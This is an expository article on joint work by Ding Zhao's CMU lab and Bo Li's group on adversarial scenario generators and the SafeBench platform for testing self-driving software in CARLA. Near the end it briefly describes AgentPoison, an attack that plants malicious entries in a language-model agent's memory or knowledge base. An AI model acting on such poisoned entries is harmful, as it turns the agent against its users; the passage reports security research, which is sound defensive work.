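# The CMU Safe AI Lab and Bo Li's Secure Learning Group: Joint Work on Testing Self-Driving Cars

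## The two groups and the testing problem they shared

Since 2020, Ding Zhao's Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and Bo Li's secure learning group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have written papers together on testing self-driving cars in simulation. An algorithm called a *scenario generator* chooses the positions, speeds or behaviour of other road users to create a *safety-critical scenario*, a traffic situation likely to end in a collision unless the car under test (the *ego vehicle*) reacts well. The researchers record whether the ego vehicle's driving software avoids the collision. Most of the experiments run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

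### Why road testing is not enough

Accidents are too rare for researchers to measure a driving system's safety by putting it on the road and counting them. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022), one of the joint papers, cites an American rate of 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive nearly 800 million miles to have ten fatal cases, and chance would still leave the estimated rate uncertain by about 30 per cent.

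Less severe dangers occur more often. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the groups' shared test platform, estimates that a safety-critical situation arises about once every 30,000 miles. The paper still concludes that a test in ordinary traffic would need hundreds of millions of miles, because these situations are varied as well as rare.

A clean record in ordinary traffic doesn't prove that a car is safe, either. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites California's 2020 report on disengagements, the moments when automated driving breaks off. At least five companies had cars that drove more than 10,000 miles without a disengagement, but usually in normal conditions. Those miles are little evidence of how the cars would handle the survey's example of a child who runs into the lane after a ball.

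Simulation makes each test mile cheap, but simulated traffic that copies real traffic is just as uneventful. Testers therefore have to change the traffic, and the two groups came to that task from different disciplines.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Zhao's doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, which the CMU Safe AI Lab lists on its site, was on accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles. This approach estimates a crash rate from far fewer test runs than simply counting crashes would require. The main tool is importance sampling. The tester simulates dangerous events much more often than they occur in reality, then weights each result to correct for this. If a scenario has probability *p* in natural traffic and *q* in the altered simulation, a crash in it counts as *p/q* of a crash.

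Suppose, for example, that the car ahead brakes violently in one run out of 10,000, that the ego vehicle crashes in a fifth of those runs, and that it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. A thousand ordinary runs will very probably contain no crash, which would give an estimated rate of zero. If the simulator instead makes the car ahead brake violently in half of the runs, a thousand runs yield about 100 crashes, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, with a statistical error of just under 10 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to be as accurate.

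The example works because the tester already knows where the danger is. If there is also a second kind of crash, such as one with a cyclist at a junction, that the altered traffic hardly ever contains, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the numbers. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that the classical methods may consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems.

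Arief and colleagues tried to fix this with a neural network. They trained it on a first batch of runs to recognise the dangerous region, searched that region for its most probable points, centred the new sampling distribution on those points, and reweighted as above. In one nine-second CARLA test, a car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle while another follows close behind. The method estimated the crash probability at about 2 in 100,000. It needed 178,832 samples to reach a given precision, compared with 431,210 for plain sampling, a modest improvement by a factor of 2.4. On a traffic-sign classifier whose errors were even rarer, the factor was 43.

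The accuracy of the estimates is harder to judge than the savings. In the driving test, the method's estimate was within about 1 per cent of a reference value from a million plain runs. But at that crash rate, a million runs include only about 20 crashes, so the reference value is itself uncertain by about a fifth. For the sign classifier, the team stopped the search after 72 hours, when it had found 100 probable failure points, although the full number was much larger.

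### Searching for failures

Li's field is adversarial machine learning, the deliberate search for inputs that break a model. She received her doctorate from Vanderbilt University in 2016 and joined Illinois in 2018 after postdoctoral work at Berkeley, according to the University of Chicago. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's internal parameters, while a *black-box attack* uses only the system's outputs. *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the first joint paper on a scenario generator, describes two approaches to black-box attacks. The attacker can query the real system many times and infer from its outputs which changes make the outcome worse, or can build a *surrogate model*. In driving tests, the surrogate is a stand-in driving agent, and researchers optimise scenarios against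 it before using them on other agents.

A surrogate helps only if the scenarios have *transferability*, the degree to which a scenario built against one system also makes other systems fail. In their survey, Ding and colleagues give the example of a surrounding car trained to steer, step by step, into one particular ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle's software is then replaced, the new software takes a route that the attacking car didn't encounter in training, and the danger most likely disappears. They suggest that the attacker should learn something more general, such as appearing suddenly from behind another vehicle.

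The groups applied the same adversarial thinking outside traffic simulation in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied controllers that learn by trial and reward while keeping a score for safety violations under a limit. Controllers that respect the limit in clean simulation can exceed it badly once small errors corrupt their observations. An attack that maximises the controller's reward is often as harmful as one aimed directly at violations, because the most rewarding behaviour lies just beyond the safety limit. In a task that rewards a simulated car for speed, this attack raised the violation score from 0.16 to 184 per episode. The reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so someone watching only the reward would notice nothing wrong. Training against such attacks brought the violation score back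 almost to zero and reduced the ordinary reward by about a tenth.

Arief and colleagues call the two aims *probabilistic evaluation*, which estimates how often a system fails, and *falsification*, which shows that it can fail. The difference affects how to interpret every number in the joint work. An attacker who finds a crash has proved that the software has a weakness, but the crash may require a coincidence that no driver will ever meet. A failure rate can be compared with that of human drivers, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding what to fix.

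The two can also help each other. Arief and colleagues recommend scenario generators as a source of the dangerous examples their network learns from, and the 2020 generator already accounted for how probable a scenario is in recorded traffic. Most of the later papers, however, focus on falsification. Their usual measure is the *collision rate*, the average number of collisions per test scenario. A high value is good for a generator and bad for a driving agent. The rate doesn't estimate how often accidents happen on real roads, because the generator selects dangerous scenarios.

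### Three families of generator

The 2022 survey gave the collaboration its common vocabulary. Its authors are Wenhao Ding, Mansur Arief, Haohong Lin and Ding Zhao of CMU, and Chejian Xu and Bo Li of Illinois. Ding and colleagues there define a driving scenario by its static environment (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the starting state of the moving objects, and the behaviour of those objects over time. A generator is then a probability distribution over scenarios with adjustable parameters, and its designer looks for the parameters that make the expected risk as high as possible:

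θ̂ = arg max E<sub>x∼p<sub>θ</sub></sub> [ g(F(x)) ]

Here *x* is a scenario, *F* the driving system, *p*<sub>θ</sub> the generator's distribution, and *g* a measure of risk. The measure can be the collision rate or something finer, such as the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. For example, a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of two seconds. A poor measure produces scenarios that are either too easy for the software or too unlikely to matter.

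The survey sorts generators by the information they use.

*Data-driven* generators use only recorded traffic. They replay logs, perturb them at random, or fit a statistical model and sample new traffic from it. The results look realistic but include few dangerous situations, because such situations are rare in ordinary traffic.

*Adversarial* generators run the driving system and use its reactions as feedback. For example, a simulated pedestrian can learn to step out at the worst moment. These generators find crashes efficiently, but they tend to concentrate on a small set of scenarios and can easily produce ones that break traffic rules.

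*Knowledge-based* generators start from rules that an expert writes by hand, or impose such rules on a learned method. For example, vehicles must not overlap, and they must face along their lane. The difficulty is putting this knowledge into a form that a neural network can use. One way to write it down is in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes that draws their parameters at random from stated ranges.

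Each family falls short on at least one of the survey's five demands (fidelity, efficiency, diversity, transferability and controllability), and the survey recommends combining them. To search broadly for weaknesses, it suggests combining recorded data with an adversarial search. To test a specific situation, it suggests modifying recorded trajectories under explicit constraints. The families are defined by their sources of information, so a single method can belong to two of them, as several of the joint generators do.

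The groups also needed a way to grade driving agents. SafeBench provides an *overall score*, a weighted sum of ten driving metrics, including collisions, red-light violations and route completion. A higher score means better driving, so a successful generator lowers the agent's score.

### The papers, the money and the people

Two more generators followed the one from 2020. *Semantically Adversarial Driving Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Integration* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) built explicit rules into the search, and *CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used cause-and-effect relations between road users. *DiffScene* (Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. An earlier workshop version (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli as a co-author instead of Aleksandr Petiushko.

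*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), the best-known language-model method in this line of work, came from Li's group alone. It is in the table because it runs on SafeBench, to which Jiawei Zhang and Chejian Xu had both contributed. A dash in the last column means the sponsor is unconfirmed.

| Paper | Year and venue | Authors by institution | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, multimodal generator | 2020 preprint; *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, 2021 | CMU: Ding, Chen, Zhao. Illinois: Li. Bosch: Kim | – |
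| Ding and colleagues, semantic generator | 2021 preprint | CMU: Ding, Lin, Zhao. Illinois: Li. Bosch: Kim | – |
| Ding and colleagues, *CausalAF* | 2021 preprint; Conference on Robot Learning, 2022 | CMU: Ding, Lin, Zhao. Illinois: Li | – |
| Ding and colleagues, survey | 2022 preprint; *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, 2023 | CMU: Ding, Arief, Lin, Zhao. Illinois: Xu, Li | National Science Foundation (NSF) |
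| Arief and colleagues, importance sampling | 2022 preprint | CMU: Arief, Cen, Zhao. Illinois: Li. Columbia: Liu, Lam. Tongji: Huang | NSF |
| Liu and colleagues, safe reinforcement learning | 2022 preprint | CMU: Liu, Guo, Cen, Zhang, Zhao. Illinois: Li. Google Brain: Tan | NSF |
| Xu and colleagues, *SafeBench* | NeurIPS, 2022 | Illinois: Xu, Lyu, Li. CMU: Ding, Liu, Wang, He, Hu, Zhao | NSF, C3 AI, Sloan Foundation |
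| Xu and colleagues, *DiffScene* | ICML workshop, 2023; AAAI, 2025 | Illinois: Xu, Li. CMU: Zhao. Gatik AI: Petiushko (2025 version) | NSF, DARPA, NASA, ARL, Sloan, Meta, AI Safety Fund, eBay |
| *ChatScene* (**Li's group alone**) | 2024 preprint | Li's group: Zhang, Xu, Li | – |

The papers acknowledge different NSF grants depending on which group led the work. The survey, the importance-sampling paper and the reinforcement-learning paper, each with a CMU first author, acknowledge award 2047454, Zhao's early-career award for probabilistic risk evaluation. *CAREER*, a poster on that project by Ding and Zhao (2024), cites the semantic generator and the survey. SafeBench and DiffScene, whose first author is Xu of Illinois, acknowledge NSF grant 2046726 along with other sponsors.

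Students did much of the work. Wenhao Ding of CMU and Chejian Xu of Illinois were equal first authors of SafeBench. Weijie Lyu is listed under Illinois in the SafeBench paper and under CMU in the software documentation, with no explanation in either. Zhao and Li co-authored work with these students, but there is no evidence of formal co-supervision in the papers, the software credits or the team list on the SafeBench website.

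In 2024, Li's homepage listed her as an associate professor at the University of Chicago. The University of Illinois now lists her as an associate professor in its computing school, and Chicago lists her as a research associate professor. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that includes her in its programme on trustworthy AI, also places her at Illinois. As of late 2026, she most likely holds her main post at Illinois and a research appointment at Chicago.

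Both groups now work on much more than cars. The CMU Safe AI Lab describes its mission as building trustworthy "generalist" AI for critical applications, with projects on unfamiliar environments, decisions under safety constraints, simulated counterparts of real systems, and physical AI for transport and healthcare. Li's group has shifted its emphasis towards language models and the agents built on them. Zhaorun Chen, a doctoral student in her Chicago lab, worked with her and others on AgentPoison (2024), an attack that plants malicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The attack was tested on three agents, including a driving agent, and succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on average while poisoning less than 0.1 per cent of the stored data.

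## The first joint scenario generators, 2020 to 2022

The first joint generator addressed a weakness in an earlier one, which Zhao's lab had built without Li. That earlier generator, *Learning to Collide* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020), placed a cyclist near a junction in CARLA. It learned the cyclist's starting position and direction, and how close the ego vehicle should come before the cyclist set off. It received a reward for bringing the two close together, a bonus for a collision, and a penalty if the cyclist started almost on the car's route. It learned using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded choices more likely.

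The program drew each of these settings from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with a single peak. But a cyclist can be dangerous on either side of the car's route. A bell curve wide enough to cover both sides would also put many cyclists in between, where the penalty applies, so training shifts the curve to one side. The program then almost never samples the other side, so there is no reward to move the curve back. Ding and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where different starting values led to different stable solutions, each covering only part of the dangerous region. They proposed flow models as a remedy.

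### A generator with several peaks

Ding and colleagues took up that proposal in their 2020 paper with Li, which Bosch partly sponsored. They described a scenario *x* by four numbers, two for the cyclist's starting position and two for the cyclist's constant velocity. The ego vehicle's route, *y*, is an input, so the generator can produce different sets of cyclists for left and right turns.

A flow model passes a bell curve through a function that a neural network has learned. The function can bend and stretch the single peak into several. It is also invertible. In one direction it turns random numbers into scenarios, and in the other it gives the exact probability density of any scenario:

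p(x) = p(f(x)) · |∂f(x)/∂x|

Here *f* maps a scenario back to its point on the bell curve, and the second factor corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around that point.

The generator has to learn which scenarios deserve a high probability, so each training sample carries a weight:

w = r + βq

The risk *r* is e<sup>−d</sup>, where *d* is the smallest distance between the car and the cyclist during the run. It would be 1 at zero distance, and is 0.37 at one metre and 0.05 at three. The scenario's likelihood in real traffic, *q*, comes from a second flow model, which the team trained on drone recordings of road users at German junctions. The constant β sets how much realism matters relative to risk. Training maximises the average of *w* log *p*(*x*), so a sample with twice the weight counts twice as much.

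Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that one cyclist rides against all normal traffic and nearly hits the car (*r* = 0.8, *q* = 0), while another takes a common path and passes a little further away (*r* = 0.6, *q* = 0.5). With β = 1 the weights are 0.8 and 1.1, so the second cyclist counts for more. With β = 0.1 they are 0.8 and 0.65, and the order reverses. Because the formula adds the two terms, a dangerous scenario that never occurs on real roads still has a positive weight.

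The generator also needs training samples from every dangerous region, and random sampling rarely hits one. The team therefore used a sampler that moves towards higher values of

c = r − γp

where *p* is the probability density that the generator currently gives the scenario, and γ sets how strongly that density counts. Suppose cyclists on the left and on the right both have a risk of 0.9. At first the generator knows neither, and *c* is 0.9 on both sides. Once it has learned the left side and *p* there has risen to 0.7, *c* on the left falls to 0.2 (with γ = 1), and the sampler heads right.

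The method is a black-box attack because the sampler finds the uphill direction by running the simulator. It adds small random changes to a scenario, runs each altered version, and averages the changes, weighting each by the *c* it produced.

In a toy problem with four peaks, a sampler that followed *r* alone got stuck on one of them. A second sampler combined risk with a general measure of uncertainty. It reached all four peaks but also wasted samples on unimportant points. The sampler that followed *c* covered all four evenly.

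### Collision rate and coverage

For the main comparison, the team drew 1,000 scenarios from each trained generator for ten routes. A simple car-following rule controlled the ego vehicle.

| Method | Simulator queries in training | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | none | 9% |
| Hand-designed scenarios | none | 35% |
| REINFORCE, one Gaussian | about 1,000 | 97% |
| REINFORCE, mixture of Gaussians | about 1,000 | 98% |
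| Grid search | 100 million | 100% |
| Flow model, uniform sampler | about 100,000 | 100% |
| Flow model, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler | about 1,000 | 100% |
| Flow model, adaptive sampler | about 3,000 | 100% |

Grid search takes 100 million queries because it tries 100 values for each of four parameters. The other counts are rough, since a person judged when the distribution of samples had become stable. The hand-designed scenarios came from a public CARLA competition. Their rate had a spread of 21 percentage points between routes, because a fixed scenario doesn't adapt to where the car is going.

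On these figures alone, there is little reason to prefer the new method to REINFORCE, which reached 97 per cent with a third of the queries. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo variant, which uses a standard gradient-guided way of drawing samples, reached 100 per cent with about 1,000 queries, but Ding and colleagues report that its samples covered only one kind of accident. A generator that produces only one kind of crash can therefore score as well as one that finds every kind.

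The real gain is coverage. Plots of the cyclists' positions and directions support this claim, but there is no numerical score. The plots also show why a mixture of Gaussians, which can in principle have several peaks, did no better than a single Gaussian. One component came to dominate during training. But plots are hard to compare across methods or papers. Later researchers have approached the problem by naming the types of crash in advance. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) built a dataset balanced across five collision types, and they still described controlling the type as challenging.

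The evidence for realism also comes from plots. Without *q*, the generator learned every risky cyclist the sampler had found, including some who rode in the opposite direction to real ones. Adding *q* removed those cyclists.

### Six learning agents

The team then replaced the car-following rule with six reinforcement learning agents. All six performed about equally well when the cyclist's starting state was uniformly random, but their performance differed clearly in the generated scenarios. This is a good reason to use such scenarios to compare agents, even if nobody knows how often they occur in reality.

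Training on the generated scenarios did not make any agent worse in the uniform ones. Its benefit in the dangerous ones varied:

- The model-based agent, which learns to predict how the scene will develop and plans accordingly, avoided the cyclist well even without this training.
- Three agents that learn from a stored memory of past experience (DDPG, DQN and SAC) improved a little.
- Two agents that learn only from their current experience (PPO and A2C) did not improve. Their collision rates rose during training and never came down.

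Ding and colleagues suggest that the variety of accidents destabilised PPO and A2C, while a memory averages over that variety. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause. DQN and A2C also controlled only acceleration along a fixed route, while the others also steered, so the six algorithms were not compared on equal terms. The team cautioned that its conclusions might hold only in this environment.

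### Writing traffic rules into the search

Recorded data can make scenarios more plausible on average, but it cannot guarantee that a particular scene obeys a particular rule. The second joint generator, Semantically Adversarial Generation (SAG), applies such rules directly. The paper first appeared in June 2021 as *Semantically Controllable Scene Generation with Guidance of Explicit Knowledge*. By its sixth version, in July 2023, it was titled *Semantically Adversarial Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Guidance* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021). In that version, SAG searches for an arrangement of objects that makes a "victim" model perform as badly as possible while satisfying a set of rules.

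They represent the scene as a tree. A region with several objects splits into four smaller regions, and the splitting continues until each region holds one object or none. Each object is a node with properties such as position and colour, and the links between nodes represent their relations. An autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data and then restore it, turns the tree into a short list of numbers, the latent code *z*. Changing *z* and decoding it produces a new scene.

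Rules come in two forms to match the tree. A node rule constrains the properties of a single object. An edge rule constrains a parent and its children, as in the paper's example that every child of a blue node must be red. The search then alternates between two steps:

1. It changes *z* to lower the victim's performance. If the victim's internal parameters are unavailable, it uses a black-box method.
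2. It decodes the scene, corrects whatever breaks a rule, and looks for a new code *z*′ that reproduces the corrected scene while staying close to *z*:

z′ = arg min [ L<sub>K</sub> + ½‖z − z′‖² ]

L<sub>K</sub> is the mismatch between the decoded scene and its corrected version. The second term stops the repair from undoing the attack. The repair takes little compute because it does not run the victim model.

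A synthetic test shows how much the rules can help. The task was to recreate a picture of coloured boxes on plates, so the right answer was known. From random starting points, the tree model had an average error of 135.1 without rules and 14.5 with them. Without rules, the tree gave no advantage, and its error was the highest of the nine methods. The best method without rules, a direct search over positions and colours, had an average error of 86.0.

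However, the rules contained part of the answer, because Ding and colleagues based them on their understanding of the target picture. The rules allowed at most two plates and required boxes on the same plate to be close together and the same colour. When the search started near the solution, direct search had a lower error than SAG (7.9 against 11.8). Correct rules are therefore most useful when the search would otherwise fail to find the solution.

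### Damage and plausibility in LiDAR scenes

The traffic experiment tested perception by attacking four models that label the points returned by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The models did not drive a car, so a failure was a mislabelled vehicle, which might or might not lead to a crash. The team trained the tree model on vehicle positions and lanes from Argoverse, a dataset of recorded driving. They then placed simulated vehicles on a highway and at a junction from CARLA and computed what a LiDAR sensor would return.

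Three rules required roads to follow the given layout, vehicles to face along their lane, and vehicles to gather while keeping a certain distance. The third was only partly a traffic rule, because its purpose was to get more vehicles into the scene.

The team compared SAG's attack, called Scene Attack, with Point Attack, which shifts individual laser points, and Pose Attack, which moves whole vehicles but ignores the rules. Within 100 search steps, Point Attack had almost no effect, while the other two quickly reduced the models' accuracy. Pose Attack sometimes did more damage than Scene Attack, but often by making vehicles overlap. A search that is allowed to break the laws of physics can cause failures in more ways, but many of those failures are of no interest to engineers.

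When the team retrained the four victim models on Pose Attack's implausible scenes, all of them got worse at labeling vehicles. PolarSeg's score fell from 0.88 to 0.01. The score is the number of points that both the model and the correct labels mark as vehicle, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Ding and colleagues attribute the damage to the difference between impossible scenes and the original training data. Training on SAG scenes improved all four models, and the weakest, PointNet++, rose from 0.52 to 0.77.

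The same score measures transferability. The team built scenes against one model and showed them to the other three, which gives three results for each target:

| Target model | Overlap after Point Attack | Overlap after Scene Attack |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 0.95 | 0.51–0.61 |
| SqueezeSegV3 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.69–0.77 |
| PolarSeg | 0.93–0.94 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.95–0.96 | 0.89–0.92 |

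Scene Attack transferred better than Point Attack in every pairing, even though Point Attack used 20,000 steps. Ding and colleagues conclude that Scene Attack successfully attacks all the models, but this overstates its effect on Cylinder3D, which still labelled vehicles well. The comparison also lacks ordinary crowded scenes that obey the same rules, so some of PointNet++'s drop in performance may reflect a general difficulty with dense traffic rather than the effect of the attack.

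Researchers still have to choose how to balance damage against plausibility. In their survey, Ding and colleagues argue that a measure of risk is not enough without realism, and that most methods of the time could not deliver both. They class the flow generator as adversarial and SAG as knowledge-based. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (July 2026) still uses this division. It says knowledge-based methods fit real safety concerns more closely, but focuses on adversarial ones for their flexibility. *KG-ASG* (2026) combines the two, as SAG did, by using knowledge about real collisions to guide an adversarial search.

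### What each field contributed

*Learning to Collide* shows what Zhao's lab already had before Li's group joined: the CARLA junction, the cyclist, the idea of treating the driving software as an environment that rewards the generator, and the plan to use a flow model. The joint paper added a search technique, taken from the literature on black-box attacks, that estimates a direction of improvement from queries alone. SAG adopted more of that field's practices: a named victim, a transfer test across models, and retraining on the attack's output.

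Autonomy testing supplied the simulator, the recorded trajectories from Germany and Argoverse, the lane rules, and a choice of situations based on official crash statistics. These kept the attacks relevant to driving. Without them, the easiest way for an attack to succeed would often have been something like the overlapping cars in Pose Attack.

### Building in causes: CausalAF

SAG's rules describe what a proper scene looks like, but not why an accident happens. *CausalAF* starts from the causes of accidents. In one of its scenarios, a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle until it is too late to brake. A generator that only imitates data may memorise the positions of the pedestrian and both vehicles without learning that the blocked view leads to the accident.

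Ding and colleagues therefore give the generator a causal graph, a diagram drawn by experts with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A flow model then builds the scenario one object at a time. It must create causes before their effects, and it can use only an object's direct causes to compute how that object behaves, so irrelevant cars elsewhere on the road don't affect the calculation.

The tests used a simple two-dimensional simulator in which the ego vehicle brakes whenever its radar detects an obstacle ahead. A crash requires both a blocked view and too short a braking distance, which rules out the crudest kinds of unrealistic collision. *CausalAF* reached collision rates of 98 per cent at a junction, 83 per cent at a pedestrian crossing and 91 per cent on a highway. The same network without the two restrictions reached 29, 35 and 53 per cent, and its results varied widely. Adding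 irrelevant vehicles made the unrestricted network steadily worse but hardly affected *CausalAF*. The older *Learning to Collide* method came closer to *CausalAF*'s rates, especially on the highway, where its 85 per cent was within the margin of variation.

The three situations had clear causes that an expert could draw in a small diagram. Ding and colleagues say their main limitation is assuming that the diagram is always correct, which may well fail in more complicated traffic. SAG depends on its experts in the same way.

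*CausalAF* also happened to test the 2020 conclusions about learning agents. The model-based agent, the most robust of the six in 2020, now had the highest collision rate of the four agents tested on scenarios from the 2020 generator, at 74 to 87 per cent after ordinary training. PPO had gained nothing from training on dangerous scenarios in 2020, but this time such training cut its collision rate in *CausalAF*'s scenarios from 80–92 per cent to 8–13 per cent. The simulators and the agents' sensors differed, so neither result refutes the other. But the 2020 team's caution about relying on one environment was justified, because a ranking of driving agents in one set-up is a poor guide to their ranking in another.

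## SafeBench: a common test platform, 2022 to 2023

The early generator papers used different simulators, driving agents and measures, so nobody could compare their collision rates directly. The two groups built SafeBench to solve this problem by running several generators and driving agents in CARLA, on the same routes and with the same scoring. Xu and colleagues presented it in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. They compared it with 15 other driving platforms. None offered dangerous scenarios from an adversarial generator, and only two offered knowledge-based ones. An unrelated safety benchmark for multimodal language models is also called SafeBench.

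### Four modules and eight situations

SafeBench has four modules. The *ego vehicle* module contains the car, its sensors and its route planner. The *agent node* trains and runs the driving software. The *scenario node* controls the road layout, the traffic lights and the other road users. The *evaluation node* records each run and computes the scores. The modules exchange messages through ROS, a common robotics framework, so a researcher can replace the driving software or the scenario generator without changing anything else.

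The eight test situations come from a list of typical pre-crash situations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Straight Obstacle | A cyclist or pedestrian appears ahead, usually from behind something that blocks the view |
| Turning Obstacle | A cyclist or pedestrian appears while the ego vehicle turns at a junction |
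| Lane Changing | The ego vehicle must overtake a slow car while another car occupies the next lane |
| Vehicle Passing | The ego vehicle must use the oncoming lane to get round a blocked one |
| Red-light Running | A crossing car runs a red light |
| Unprotected Left-turn | The ego vehicle turns left across an oncoming car |
| Right-turn | The ego vehicle turns right with a crossing car in front |
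| Crossing Negotiation | Two cars meet at a junction without traffic lights |

Each situation has ten routes, which differ in their lanes, junctions, signs and surroundings. Each also has a benign version, in which the other vehicles drive on autopilot.

### Four generators

Two of the generators are adversarial. Ding and colleagues in Zhao's lab designed *Learning-to-collide* for a cyclist at a junction, and the SafeBench team adapted it to all eight situations. *AdvSim*, by Jingkang Wang and colleagues (2021), alters the path of a surrounding vehicle, using a simple model of steering to keep the new path physically drivable. The search method, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results of past runs to estimate which changes are most promising and tries those next.

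The other two are knowledge-based. *Carla Scenario Generator* comes from CARLA's open-source tools. Hand-written rules define the situation, and a grid search tries the parameter values. *Adversarial Trajectory Optimization*, by Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues (2022), also searches for harmful paths, but under explicit constraints. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move through the search space towards the best ones found so far.

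The team did not include the joint flow generator of 2020 in SafeBench. SafeBench also has no measure of coverage, so it can compare how often generators succeed but not how many kinds of crash they find.

### From 3,140 scenarios to 2,352

The team produced the test set in three steps:

1. They trained a surrogate driving agent in benign traffic, for the generators that need one to search against.
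2. They ran the four generators on all 80 routes and kept nine or ten scenarios per generator and route, 3,140 in total.
3. They ran every scenario on four other agents and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of them crashed.

The four agents used the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG, SAC, PPO and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG). Each received only four numbers as input: the distance to the next point on the route, the forward speed, the turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. Xu and colleagues argue that selecting scenarios that defeat several agents wastes fewer test runs, because these scenarios are more likely to expose a weakness in the next agent.

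| Generator | Scenarios generated | Scenarios kept | Surrogate's collision rate before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | 800 | 481 | 0.489 | 0.789 |
| AdvSim | 800 | 585 | 0.620 | 0.787 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 740 | 629 | 0.670 | 0.773 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 800 | 657 | 0.734 | 0.811 |

*Adversarial Trajectory Optimization* had the highest collision rate both before and after selection. The differences after selection are small, and some of the rates are based on very few scenarios. Selection kept only 13 of the 100 *Learning-to-collide* scenarios for Turning Obstacle, the situation the method was designed for. Its collision rate there rose from 0.140 to 0.923, or 12 crashes in 13 runs. The average in the table gives those 13 scenarios the same weight as the 100 from Lane Changing. If every scenario counts equally, *Learning-to-collide*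 drops from second place to third, behind *AdvSim*.

The share of scenarios kept is also SafeBench's measure of transferability. *Carla Scenario Generator* did best on this measure, and Xu and colleagues conclude that about 85 per cent of its scenarios cause crashes in unseen agents. But one of the four agents, the SAC agent, was nearly the same as the surrogate. Both used SAC with the same four inputs, and they differed only in the random seed used for training. A scenario that worked on the surrogate would therefore often work on this agent too, and would then need to cause only one more crash to be kept.

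In some situations the surrogate made little difference. It crashed in only 32 per cent of *Carla Scenario Generator*'s Lane Changing scenarios, yet all 90 passed the selection because other agents crashed in them. In Vehicle Passing, the surrogate crashed in 90 to 93 per cent of the scenarios from each generator, apparently because the manoeuvre was too hard for these agents.

### Working out an overall score

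SafeBench groups its ten metrics into safety, functionality (how well the car follows and completes its route) and etiquette (how smoothly it drives). It first turns each metric *m* into a credit between 0 and 1, using a fixed maximum for that metric. The credit is *m*/*m*<sub>max</sub> if a high value is good and 1 − *m*/*m*<sub>max</sub> if a low value is good. The overall score is the weighted sum of the credits. With the weights that Xu and colleagues give in their appendix, the calculation for PPO with the four basic inputs is:

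| Metric | PPO's result | Maximum | Credit | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.603 | 1 | 0.397 | 0.495 | 0.1965 |
| Red lights run | 0.287 | 1 | 0.713 | 0.099 | 0.0706 |
| Stop signs run | 0.150 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.099 | 0.0842 |
| Distance off the road | 0.099 | 50 | 0.998 | 0.099 | 0.0988 |
| Route following | 0.901 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.050 | 0.0451 |
| Route completion | 0.751 | 1 | 0.751 | 0.050 | 0.0376 |
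| Time to finish | 18.021 | 60 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.0350 |
| Acceleration | 2.461 | 8 | 0.692 | 0.020 | 0.0138 |
| Turning speed | 1.506 | 3 | 0.498 | 0.020 | 0.0100 |
| Lane invasions | 3.528 | 20 | 0.824 | 0.020 | 0.0165 |

The total is 0.608 rather than the published 0.606 because the rounded weights add up to 1.002. The unrounded weights give 0.606. Under them, collisions count five times as much as each of the other safety metrics, ten times as much as each functionality metric and 25 times as much as each etiquette metric.

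Collision rates largely determine the ranking. PPO's overall score was 0.107 higher than SAC's, but its lower collision rate alone added 0.112, so PPO had no net advantage on the other nine metrics.

The weights also give a car a high score for doing nothing. A car that stayed parked at the start of its route would score about 0.90 if nothing hit it, even with no credit for completion or time. None of the trained agents scored above 0.85, even in benign traffic. A high overall score therefore means little without the route completion figure.

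### How the driving agents performed

| Agent (four basic inputs) | Overall score, benign | Overall score, dangerous | Collision rate, dangerous | Route completed, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.780 | 47% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.829 | 65% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 0.783 | 67% |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 0.603 | 75% |

PPO's dangerous score is 0.622 here, where the eight situations have equal weight, and 0.606 in the worked example, which pools all 2,352 scenarios. The pooled score is lower because PPO did worst in Lane Changing and Vehicle Passing, which kept the most scenarios, 389 each.

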